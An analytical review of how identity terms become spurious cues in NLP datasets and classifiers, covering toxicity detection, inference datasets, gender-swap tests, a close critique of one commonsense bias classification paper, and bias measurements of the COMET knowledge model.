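Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should make any label more likely, at least in a test of language understanding. They call a task that meets this condition a "competency problem." Their reasoning is that the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow "not." A model that relies on the word alone has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how to understand them.

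They acknowledge that a system for sorting real reviews would do better by using "amazing." *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes further and treats such words as legitimate evidence, because a sentiment task measures emotional words. The same could be true of "dishonest" in "lawyers are dishonest." Using "lawyers" as evidence is much harder to defend, because the group term doesn't make a statement an insult.

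Gardner and colleagues also model how the links arise. Imagine a writer who thinks of equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable statements about lawyers, but discards a fraction r of the favorable ones. The unfavorable share of what remains is:

1 / (2 − r)

If a writer starts with equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable statements and discards half of the favorable ones, two thirds of the rest are unfavorable. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more statements in the same way leaves the skew unchanged and makes it more statistically significant. Adding writers reduces the skew if their prejudices cancel out, but not if they share a stereotype.

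To see whether models learn such links, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models inputs of a single word. They compared the probability assigned to each label for the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and for 50 weakly linked words. In a version of ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI, the probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. The difference was only 2 points for RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

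### Why equal counts don't remove a skew

Suppose the dataset's makers collect more statements about B in the same way, until it has 400 like A. If 30% are still negative, B has 120 negative statements and 280 others. The effect of swapping A for B depends only on the two groups' odds of being negative:

before: (12 / 28) / (40 / 360) = 3.86

after: (120 / 280) / (40 / 360) = 3.86

The groups now have equal counts, but the swap still flips the label in the example. B's z-statistic has risen from 4.2 to 13.3 against the same 10% baseline. Cutting A to 40 statements wouldn't help either if 10% of them were still negative.

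Adding 80 neutral statements about B to the original data would give B 12 negative statements out of 120, or 10%, the same rate as A. Swapping the terms would then no longer change the prediction, although A would still have more than three times as many statements.

Equal counts do help with C, which has too few examples. With 400 statements about C, the negative share would be close to the rate at which contributors write negative statements about the group. If that rate is 10%, the false link disappears, but if the contributors are prejudiced against C, the classifier learns their prejudice more reliably.

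A group that never appears in the data has no likelihood ratio. A naive Bayes classifier then relies on the other words and the most common label, so it may miss an insult in unfamiliar words. A classifier built on a pretrained language model can also use what it learned about the group in pretraining, including any prejudice. A commonsense polarity classifier can be trained on skewed predicates for some groups and too few examples of others.

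### Identity terms in toxicity data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labeled as toxic or not. Early versions showed the effect of a skewed link by giving high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man."

Many identity terms were much more common in the toxic comments than in the data as a whole. The likelihood ratios below are estimates from these rounded percentages, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set.

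| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 13 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 9 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |

By this estimate, more than half of the comments with "gay" were toxic. The classifier was a neural network that could have used context to tell an insult from a plain statement. But Dixon and colleagues point out that when harmless examples are scarce, the network makes too few errors on them during training to learn the difference.

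To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages about the most affected groups from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing each term into line with that of the whole dataset. They balanced texts of different lengths separately because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead.

The test set contained 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into harmless or toxic templates. The classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of harmless sentences they labeled toxic, varied between identity terms. These differences fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The targeted passages added less than 4% to the training data and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary comments. Most of the differences remained, perhaps partly because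 encyclopedia prose differs from comments.

Ravuru and Srivastava found the same kind of link in CivilComments, a larger set of online comments. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on it and measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about eight identities. BERT was 92.6% accurate overall but only 59.0% accurate on its worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 55.7%, despite its more extensive pretraining. They then balanced the labels among comments with and without certain words, many of them identity terms, and retrained each model's last layer on the balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models.

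Weakening the link can also make a model worse at detecting abuse. In one comparison of two ways to choose the words, the one that made a model more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities made it less accurate on toxic comments about each. A model that no longer treats "gay" as a sign of abuse may miss some real abuse of gay people.

### Cues in SNLI

In SNLI, words also became cues to the label because of how crowd workers wrote their sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions, even though the labels describe how a sentence relates to its caption. The classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

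Workers had evidently used shortcuts. "Outdoors" and "animal" were signs of a true sentence, and both ideas appear in the example in SNLI's instructions. "Nobody," "sleeping" and "cat" were signs of a false one, "cat" probably because many of the photos show dogs. Proebsting and Poliak found that similar classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share a set of cues that differs from the workers'.

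Group terms can become cues in this way even when no sentence insults the group. Workers often made a true sentence by leaving out a person's gender, which made "person" and "human" more common in true sentences. Rudinger and colleagues found that workers often made a false sentence by changing someone's race. A classifier could learn from this that a sentence naming a race is likely to be false.

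The cues also made models look better than they were. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy examples, which the classifier had solved without the caption, and hard examples, which it had not. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples but 69% to 73% on the hard ones.

Deleting the easy examples from the training data may not solve the problem. If the makers remove every false sentence with "no," the word remains only in true and undecided sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Similarly, deleting the 12 negative statements about B in the worked example would leave only harmless ones, so the term would become a cue that a statement is not negative. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

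### Swapping the gender in inference models

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether changing one gender word changes a model's answer. They used sentences that mentioned one of 38 occupations without revealing the person's gender, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park." They paired each sentence with "This text talks about a female occupation" and then with the same statement using "male" instead of "female". The model had to classify the second sentence in each pair as true or false.

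The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and BART on SNLI, and separately on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. They then repeated the training after adding copies of sentences about occupations in which they had swapped "his" and "her" and other gendered words. The table shows how often a model gave both versions of a sentence the same answer, and the average gap between the probabilities it gave that each was true. An unbiased model would score 100% and 0.

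| Model and training data | Same answer, original training | Same answer, with swapped copies | Gap in points, original training | Gap in points, with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 51% | 57% | 43 | 35 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 72% | 52% | 27 | 34 |
| BART, SNLI | 61% | 62% | 35 | 32 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 72% | 87% | 24 | 15 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 64% | 66% | 22 | 21 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 86% | 75% | 16 | 21 |

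The swapped copies consistently helped BERT. Sharma and colleagues report slight improvements for the other two models, but RoBERTa got clearly worse on SNLI, as did BART on MultiNLI. They attribute the remaining bias to pretraining, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by comparing models with different pretraining data.

With the original training, the models gave the stereotypical version the higher probability in 65% to 78% of cases. Some of this may be a general bias toward "male." When fine-tuned on SNLI, BERT rated the male version more probable for 98% of sentences about typically male occupations, but rated the female version more probable for only 37% of those about typically female ones.

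The test probably exaggerates the errors, because Sharma and colleagues removed the "undecided" option, which would often be the best answer. A "female occupation" could also mean one that mostly women do, in which case "true" is a reasonable answer for nurses.

### Do large pretrained models still learn such cues?

During fine-tuning, large language models can still pick up features of the data that have nothing to do with the task, because each update reflects everything the examples have in common. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned to the political right, and the model's answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right. They then found the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and trained again with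 changes in that direction blocked, which reduced the shift by more than half.

Uneven training data doesn't always produce a learned association. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) varied the share of training examples with a misleading pattern from 10% to 90%. Performance often, but not always, fell at 90%. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation, found little reliance on such patterns in fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. When only the last part of the model was trained, removing a misleading feature almost never changed the answer. The largest effect was in a fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which changed 11% of its answers on one dataset.

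Models also benefit from familiar cues without fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) prompted eight large language models with new inference questions, some written in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. They then deleted all the nouns, which should make most questions very hard to answer. The models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style questions, compared with 37% to 57% on the others. But with the nouns in place, the models could answer the questions without those cues, getting 93% to 98% of them right.

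People who use a model but can't retrain it may be able to remove the effect of a group term. Matton and colleagues have a second model rewrite a text once for each group, then average the original model's predictions for those versions. In the worked example, the sentence would get 46%, the average of 30% and 62%, whether it originally mentioned A or B, though 46% may not be an accurate probability. In tests on six language models, a version of this method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

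## A polarity classifier trained on unevenly distributed groups

In *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained the language model BERT to label commonsense sentences positive, neutral or negative. They tried three methods to stop it from relying on group terms and reported accuracy gains of about 1 to 10 percentage points. These gains are weak evidence that the methods work. The classifier almost certainly gave the same label to every sentence in the religion category, which was the smallest, and the largest gains may come from testing it on near copies of its training sentences.

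Lee and Kim wanted to keep a classifier from labeling a sentence negative because of the country it names. "Iraq causes war" and "Sweden causes war" make the same claim about different countries, so they should get the same label. A classifier can learn to label only the first one negative when the sentences about Iraq in its training data are negative more often than those about Sweden.

Mehrabi and colleagues hid the group terms from the two automatic classifiers in their audit of ConceptNet and GenericsKB, so those classifiers couldn't make this mistake. BERT's training and test data both included the terms.

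### Where the 10,581 labels come from

Three people labeled each sentence in the training and test data, producing 10,581 labels. Lee and Kim report 3,227 sentences, but that would make only 9,681 labels. The figure is probably a typo for 3,527, which is a third of 10,581.

The labels very likely come from Mehrabi and colleagues. Three crowd workers rated each of about 1,500 statements from ConceptNet and GenericsKB, and about 1,000 from each of two versions of COMET. The total is a little over 3,500 statements, which is consistent with 3,527. Their repository, *Commonsense bias*, has a folder of these ratings for both the knowledge bases and the models.

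If this is the source, a model generated more than half of the sentences. "Iraq causes war" may be one of them, since Causes was one of only three relations the COMET samples used.

The crowd workers who assigned the labels were looking for favoritism and prejudice, and they could see the group term. Some may have considered an accusation prejudiced when it was about one country and fair when it was about another. A classifier that relies on the country's name would then match their labels better than one that ignores it, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier is less biased.

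The workers often disagreed, too. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.38 for ConceptNet, 0.50 for GenericsKB and about 0.65 for the COMET samples. No classifier can match all three labels when two workers call a sentence neutral and the third calls it prejudiced.

The four categories have very unequal shares of the labels, but these shares are close to those of the terms that Mehrabi and colleagues took from StereoSet for their search:

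| Category | Share of the 10,581 labels | Share of the 321 StereoSet terms |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 42.28% | 46% |
| Profession | 39.29% | 37% |
| Gender | 14.80% | 12% |
| Religion | 3.6% | 4% |

With the eight terms they added, origin's share of the full list is 48%, and the other shares hardly change.

The COMET samples would explain the match if they are part of the data. A sample of about 1,000 triples is roughly three for each of the 329 terms. If every term has the same number of sentences, a category's share of the sentences equals its share of the terms. The 12 religion terms would then account for 36 sentences from each version of COMET, regardless of how often religion comes up in human or model-generated text.

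The category imbalance therefore comes largely from the list. A list with 100 religion terms would have produced a very different dataset from the same sources, so the 3.6% does not show that commonsense data contains little about religion.

### One label for every sentence

Lee and Kim report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for each category. The last three appear to be averages across labels, weighted by the number of test sentences with each label. Readers can use the four measures together to detect majority-class prediction, where a classifier gives every input the most common label.

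Let p be the share of test sentences with the commonest label, which here is probably "neutral." A classifier that always answers "neutral" gets these results:

- Its accuracy is p, because it is right about all the neutral sentences and wrong about the rest.
- Its recall is 1 for "neutral" and 0 for the other two labels, so the weighted average is p × 1 = p.
- Its precision for "neutral" is p, because that is the share of its "neutral" answers that are right. The other labels have no answers to check and count as 0 by convention. The weighted average is p × p = p².
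- Its F1 for "neutral" is 2p/(1 + p), and 0 for the others. The weighted average is p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p).

If exactly two thirds of the test sentences about religion have the commonest label, the formulas give the published results to the last digit:

| Measure | Formula | p = 2/3 | Reported for religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p | 66.67% | 66.67% |
| Weighted precision | p² | 44.44% | 44.44% |
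| Weighted recall | p | 66.67% | 66.67% |
| Weighted F1 | 2p²/(1 + p) | 53.33% | 53.33% |

The match between accuracy and recall means little, since weighted recall always equals accuracy. But a classifier that used all three labels would be very unlikely to have a precision equal to the square of its accuracy and an F1 that also fits the pattern. The first gender result fits the same pattern with p = 0.68, which gives a precision of 46.24% and an F1 of 55.05%.

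An accuracy of 66.67% does not show that the classifier learned anything about religion. If the most common label was "neutral," the classifier found none of the insults and none of the praise. An unweighted F1, which counts the three labels equally, would have shown this more clearly, at only 26.7%.

Label imbalance probably contributed by making "neutral" a safe guess, and category imbalance by leaving few examples from which to learn anything better. A 3.6% share of the 3,527 sentences is about 127. If a fifth of those were used for testing, the test set had about 25 of them, and a single answer changed the accuracy on them by about four percentage points.

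Lee and Kim found that accuracy was lower in categories with less data, but the correlation was modest (0.35), with the amount of data accounting for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the correlation may also come from differences in label balance rather than from learning. A classifier that always gives the most common label is more accurate in a category with 80% neutral sentences than in one with 60%, regardless of how many sentences each category has.

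### Hiding a term to measure its influence

To find out how much a group term affects the classifier, Lee and Kim compared its predictions with the term visible and with the term masked. Suppose a classifier scores sentences from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and gives "Iraq causes war" −0.7 but only −0.5 when the country is hidden. The influence of "Iraq" in that sentence is then −0.2. These are the published values for broader groups of terms:

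| Terms | Category | Influence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | origin | −0.14 |
| Hindu | religion | −0.13 |
| Americas | origin | −0.12 |
| Asia | origin | −0.11 |
| Female | gender | −0.11 |
| Europe | origin | −0.09 |
| Muslim | religion | −0.08 |
| Male | gender | −0.05 |
| Industry and manufacturing | profession | −0.05 |
| Science and technology | profession | −0.04 |
| Art and entertainment | profession | 0.03 |
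| Healthcare and medicine | profession | 0.04 |
| Christian | religion | 0.08 |

Lee and Kim interpret a negative value as a negative perception of the group and a positive value as a preference for it. This would mean the classifier has a negative perception of people from every continent listed and of both men and women, which seems unlikely. Ten of the 13 values are negative, possibly because BERT classifies a sentence as more positive or neutral when it contains the mask than when it contains almost any real word.

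Such an effect would shift all the values by a similar amount, so the differences between groups are more informative than the values themselves. The difference is 0.05 between Europe and Africa, 0.06 between men and women, and 0.21 between Christians and Hindus.

A more recent test had the same difficulty with its neutral control. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 language models on reasoning problems with names from seven nationality groups, and on the same problems with the letters X and Y instead of names. For 23 of the models, the score for every nationality was within 4.7 percentage points of the score with letters. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small model, scored 13 to 34 points lower with names from each nationality than with letters. The part of the drop shared by all seven groups comes from using names at all, so only the differences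 between groups could be nationality bias.

Even that variation came mostly from refusals. The model refused to answer 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy was between 51% and 57% for every nationality. The masking values for BERT are also averages, so a group's value could come from a small shift in every sentence or a large shift in a few.

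The values have no error margins, which matters most for religion. If its roughly 127 sentences are spread over 12 terms, the average term has about 11. If a term's influence varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 11 sentences would have a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the Muslim value and more than two thirds of the Hindu one. The contrast between Christians and Hindus may be real, but a few unusual sentences could also have produced it.

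Lee and Kim also give the wrong average for professions. They report −0.02, which is the sum of the four values, but the average is −0.005.

The masking results for religion also appear to conflict with the classifier that gave every religion sentence the same label, since hiding a word can't change a label that is always the same. The values may come from a classifier trained on all four categories, or from probabilities that changed without changing the label. In either case, a classifier that ignores the sentence can still pass a test of whether swapping groups changes its answer.

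### Replacing "Iraq" with a broader term

The first remedy replaces group terms with broader ones from a hierarchy. For example, "Iraq" might become "Asia" at the first level and a general word for a person's origin at the second. Lee and Kim tested both levels.

The first level helps when the data has few sentences about each country. If there are three sentences about Laos, two about Nepal and four about Oman, the classifier can't learn much about any of them. Replacing all three names with "Asia" gives it nine sentences to learn from. But "Iraq causes war" and "Sweden causes war" become sentences about Asia and Europe, and the classifier may have learned that one continent is worse than the other. The two sentences are certain to get the same label only if the second level replaces both countries with the same word. This is close to masking the term, which Mehrabi and colleagues had already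 done.

*Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) applied this idea earlier to hate speech detection. It replaced sensitive words with hypernyms, words for a broader class, as "color" is for "red." It warns that a hypernym is useless if it doesn't already appear in the text. This is probably because the classifier sees the new word only in place of the old one, and so learns the same association with it. The paper also argues that replacing a name with a label for its type, such as "location," removes too much of a sentence's content.

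*Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* tested a way to remove stereotype-related cues from classifiers of reviews and social media posts. Removing cues unrelated to the label reduced disparities between groups and hardly affected accuracy, but when the cues were closely connected to the label, removal tended to make both accuracy and disparities worse. The crowd workers' labels could be either unrelated or closely connected to such cues, since the workers could see which group each statement was about.

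Two examples suggest that broader terms can help. The original classifier mislabeled a sentence containing "boy," and both levels of replacement corrected the error. It also mislabeled a sentence containing "jihad," but only the second level corrected that error. A first-level term for "jihad" would probably still refer to Islam, so the classifier could have used the religion as a cue.

Lee and Kim report that broader terms raised accuracy by 2.33 percentage points when each sentence counted once. But the gains they report for the two steps add up to 2.52 points, with 1.57 from the original terms to the first level and 0.95 from the first level to the second. When all 10,581 labels counted, the two gains were 0.23 and 5.23 points, a total of 5.46. When the four categories were reported separately, the average gain was only 0.28 points.

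The gain of 2.33 points could be luck. If the test set is a fifth of the 3,527 sentences, or about 705, the gain is about 16 sentences. Broader terms could have produced it by correcting 43 mistakes and introducing 27 new ones, but 70 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. The actual counts could make the evidence for a real gain stronger or weaker. Repeating the training several times with different random choices would show how stable the gain is.

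Several other results suggest caution:

- The religion results are the same with the original terms and at both levels of replacement. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label won't react to a change in wording, so these results can't show whether broader terms help or harm.
- Two rows of results are identical in every figure. This can happen if the classifier makes the same predictions in both cases, but it could also be a copying error.
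- The results for gender before any remedy are not the same throughout. A different selection of test sentences could explain this, in which case the difference shows how much accuracy can vary without any remedy at all.

### Rewording what the sentences say

The second remedy adds training data. Lee and Kim chose sentences whose group terms had a strong influence in the masking test and had ChatGPT supply synonyms for the predicates. For example, "causes war" might become "leads to war," with the same group term and label. They compared this with standard augmentation, which adds data without selecting sentences this way. The third remedy combines the reworded sentences with broader terms.

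They describe religion and origin as the categories with little data, although origin is the largest of the four. The detailed results are for religion and gender, which are in fact the two smallest. The table gives average accuracy across datasets of different sizes:

| Method | Religion | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 84.18% | 85.00% |
| Rewording for influential terms | 85.55% | 85.45% |
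| Rewording and first-level terms | 95.34% | 90.89% |
| Rewording and second-level terms | 94.69% | 90.60% |

Choosing sentences by the influence of their group terms made little difference, adding 1.37 points for religion and 0.45 for gender. Combining this selection with broader terms did much better. The first level of broader terms did slightly better than the second in both categories. This conflicts with the earlier finding that the broadest terms work best, although the second level gained more from additional data.

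The headline gains are larger than these averages support. Lee and Kim report that the combined method beat rewording alone by 8.82 points and standard augmentation by 9.96. Those are the averages of the gains they give for religion and gender, but the gains for gender don't match the accuracies:

| Gain of the combined method | Religion, reported | Religion, from the accuracies | Gender, reported | Gender, from the accuracies |
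|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over rewording alone | 9.90 | 9.79 | 7.74 | 5.44 |
| Over standard augmentation | 11.27 | 11.16 | 8.65 | 5.89 |

Even with the better of the two levels, the average gains calculated from the accuracies are 7.6 and 8.5 points. The headline gain of 0.96 points for rewording over standard augmentation is also slightly above the table's average of 0.91.

Rewording doesn't address the cause of the "Iraq" problem either. If ChatGPT rewords all of a group's sentences equally often, the share that are negative stays the same, and so does the link between the group term and the label. A classifier can learn more ways to express an insult from reworded predicates, but it can't learn from them that a group also appears in ordinary sentences, which the harmless passages in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were meant to show.

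### Copies in the training and test data

The jump in accuracy for religion needs another explanation. The classifier scored 66.67% by giving every sentence the same label, but averaged 84.18% with standard augmentation, before anything was done to reduce the influence of group terms. The extra training data could have taught it to tell the labels apart. But if augmented versions of the same sentence ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognized them from training.

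Suppose the data contains "Lawyers are dishonest" and four reworded versions of it, such as "Lawyers are untruthful," and a program randomly assigns 80% of all sentences to training and 20% to testing. For any version in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is:

1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

The classifier could then do well on the test by memorizing that this sentence about lawyers was negative, without having to learn what "untruthful" means.

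Replacing specific terms with broader ones could make the copying worse. "Iraq causes war" and "Iran causes war" might both become "Asia causes war," with one in the training set and the other in the test set. This could explain why accuracy rose so much when Lee and Kim combined the two methods, though each alone brought only a small gain. But the methods may really work better together.

The three labels per sentence create the same risk even without rewording. If the 10,581 labels are separate entries and are split at random, each test entry shares its sentence with two others, and the chance that at least one of those is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The copies will usually have the same label, though the workers sometimes disagreed.

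In the religion category, accuracy rose with the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.91 for rewording and 0.79 for standard augmentation. Both explanations predict this, because a classifier learns more from more examples, and more versions of each sentence give it more copies to recognize.

To separate the two, researchers would have to split the original sentences into training and test sets before rewording the training sentences. All three labels for a sentence would have to stay in the same set, as would any sentences that become identical when reworded with broader terms. If the combined method still reached about 95% for religion, and found insults and praise as well as neutral statements, the gain would be real. The crowd workers' ratings are public, so other researchers could run this experiment.

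The detailed results come from the preprint. The abstract of the version published in the journal *IEEE Access* gives the same four main gains of 2.33, 0.96, 8.82 and 9.96 percent.

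## What COMET and a story generator produce after training on ConceptNet

COMET is a language model trained on ConceptNet triples to generate new ones. Mehrabi and colleagues prompted it with the 329 group terms, and the regard classifier labeled about 22% of its statements positive or negative, compared with 3.4% of the matched statements in ConceptNet. Much of the difference may come from how they prompted it and from COMET's underlying language model. Retraining COMET without the polarized triples hardly changed the share of its statements labeled positive or negative.

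### How COMET writes a triple

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built *COMET* from OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They fine-tuned it to predict the last part of a triple from the first two. For example, given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, it had to produce "have energy." The trained model can complete combinations of subject and relation that it has never seen.

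People judged 91.7% of COMET's ConceptNet-style triples correct when it produced only its most probable answer. About 59% of the triples were not in the training data, although some of these were only shorter versions of training triples.

A copy of the model without GPT's pretraining did worse, with 83.5% of its output judged correct. The only training triple about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. COMET completed "mango IsA" with "fruit," while the copy produced "spice," a reasonable guess from the salsa triple alone. COMET must have learned that a mango is a fruit from GPT's pretraining text, and it could have learned stereotypes from the same text.

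### From 3.4% to 22%

Mehrabi and colleagues combined each of the 329 terms with each of COMET's 34 relations and kept the ten most probable answers to each pair, which gives 111,860 statements. They masked the group terms and applied the same two classifiers as before. The table compares the share of polarized statements in ConceptNet and in COMET's output. The ConceptNet figures for the categories are rough, since they conflict with the overall figures.

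| Category | ConceptNet, regard | COMET, regard | ConceptNet, sentiment | COMET, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.2% | 20.4% | 2.3% | 35.5% |
| Religion | 10.0% | 31.2% | 4.4% | 41.4% |
| Gender | 5.9% | 23.9% | 4.5% | 40.8% |
| Profession | 13.0% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 38.4% |
| Overall | 3.4% | 21.8% | 4.5% | 37.4% |

About 25% of COMET's statements about religion showed negative regard, and most of the non-neutral ones were negative. One negative statement was (muslim, Causes, terrorism).

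COMET's results include 340 statements for every term, so its rates are more reliable than the many ConceptNet rates that come from small samples. If every term had the same underlying rate of 22%, chance would give the rates a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 8 points, so COMET's output does differ between groups.

An early version of the paper described the bias as "amplified" compared with ConceptNet. The published version reports only that the problem still exists in COMET. But in Gruet's news article, which appeared after publication, one of the researchers said that the biased data "tends to be amplified."

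### Why the increase isn't proof of amplification

One problem is that COMET answered every relation equally often, while ConceptNet has many triples for some relations and few for others. Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 statements about a country. 900 are about where things are, and 2% of those are polarized. The other 100 are about what the country causes, and 40% of those are polarized. Overall, 58 statements (5.8%) are polarized. If a model writes equal numbers of each kind, 21% of its statements will be polarized, more than three times the original share, even if it copies both rates exactly.

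The differences between categories fit this explanation. The polarized share, measured by regard, rose about ninefold for origin but only 1.6-fold for professions. Much of what ConceptNet contains about origin terms is probably geography, but COMET also had to generate statements about what each country or nationality desires, causes and is capable of.

The wording of a relation can also affect the sentiment score. MotivatedByGoal becomes something like "motivated by goal" in a sentence, and VADER may count "motivated" as positive, whatever follows it. One in 34 of COMET's statements uses this relation.

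COMET-style models also repeat some answers across all kinds of subjects. In *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, Nguyen and Razniewski (2021) fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on ConceptNet and asked it about 10,926 subjects, most of which had nothing to do with social groups. Its most common answer for Causes was "death," which it gave 2,504 times, or for about 23% of the subjects. Mehrabi and colleagues list (policeman, Causes, death) as an example of bias, but COMET may also answer "death" for many unrelated subjects. They could have checked this by asking COMET the same questions about things like chairs and rivers.

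Nguyen and Razniewski did find one clear but harmless case of amplification. "Sock drawer" was the third most common location in the model's output, but only the 190th most common in ConceptNet. They also found that the models often turned words that merely occur together into facts, such as (locomotive, AtLocation, bus stop). The triple about Muslims and terrorism could be a mistake of this kind, since news reports often mention the two together, but that would not make it any less harmful to anyone who used COMET as a source of facts.

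The comparison also uses the wrong version of ConceptNet. Mehrabi and colleagues counted triples in release 5.7, which includes entries from Wiktionary. COMET was trained on 100,000 triples selected from Open Mind Common Sense, the part of ConceptNet that volunteers wrote. The polarized share of those triples could be well above or below 3.4%. A fair test would apply the classifiers to the training triples and compare the results with those for COMET's answers, one relation at a time.

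### Stories about groups

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a story generator from *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a version of GPT-2 with two further rounds of training. The first round used sentences made from ConceptNet and ATOMIC triples, such as "eiffel tower is at paris." The second used 98,162 five-sentence stories, and also trained the model to distinguish real stories from ones with shuffled, replaced or repeated sentences.

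To test the story generator, Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 opening sentences with a gap for the group term, such as "People are discussing about people from XYZ." Filling the gaps gave about 3,000 prompts, from which the generator produced about 12,000 sentences. Across religion terms, the share of sentences with negative sentiment ranged from 0% to 60%. In one story, the narrator tries to convince people that Hinduism is wrong and gets into a fight with a friend. Another story praises the skills of people from Germany.

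These percentages are much less reliable than those for COMET. The average term had about nine stories and 36 sentences. A rate of 60% based on 36 independent sentences has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the true error is larger because sentences in the same story tend to be similar in tone. Many of the prompts are also about opinions. The prompt "People are talking about what they think of church" is likely to produce praise or criticism, as it would if "church" were replaced with "a restaurant".

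The generated stories don't isolate ConceptNet's effect, because the generator could have learned a prejudice from GPT-2's web text, ConceptNet, ATOMIC or the story collection it was trained on. Mehrabi and colleagues could have narrowed this down by giving the same prompts to a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on that collection.

Models can write stereotyped stories without a knowledge base. *StereoTales* found harmful associations in general-purpose models, and these varied with the language of the prompt, as the models adapted their stereotypes to the culture that language suggested.

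### Retraining on neutral triples

If COMET's bias comes from polarized triples, removing them from the training data should remove most of it. Mehrabi and colleagues dropped every triple that either classifier labeled positive or negative, then trained a new COMET on the rest. They repeated the test with all 34 relations. For each model, three crowd workers also judged whether each of about 1,000 triples was neutral toward the group and whether it was valid common sense.

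| Measure | Original COMET | Filtered COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Variance of neutral share between terms, sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Variance of neutral share between terms, regard | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Measured by regard, the share of COMET's answers that were polarized fell only from 21.8% to 21.4% after filtering. The most likely explanation is that most of the polarized answers come from GPT's pretraining, which the filter didn't affect.

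Other explanations are possible. The classifiers make many mistakes, so some prejudiced triples must have passed the filter. If the filter covered only triples about groups, COMET could still have learned from a triple about war that "death" is a good answer for Causes. The version of COMET without pretraining would have been a useful comparison, since it could have learned prejudices only from ConceptNet. Bosselut and colleagues had already built one, but Mehrabi and colleagues don't report testing it.

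People noticed a larger improvement than the classifiers did. They rated only answers for CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty, and the filter may have had more effect on these relations than on the other 31. Here are their ratings by category:

| Category | Neutral, original | Neutral, filtered | Valid, original | Valid, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
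| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |

Some of the gain in neutrality could come from triples that make no sense, since these are unlikely to insult a group. This may have happened with origin and religion, where validity fell by 10 or 11 points. It can't explain the 5-point rise in neutrality for professions, where the triples remained just as valid.

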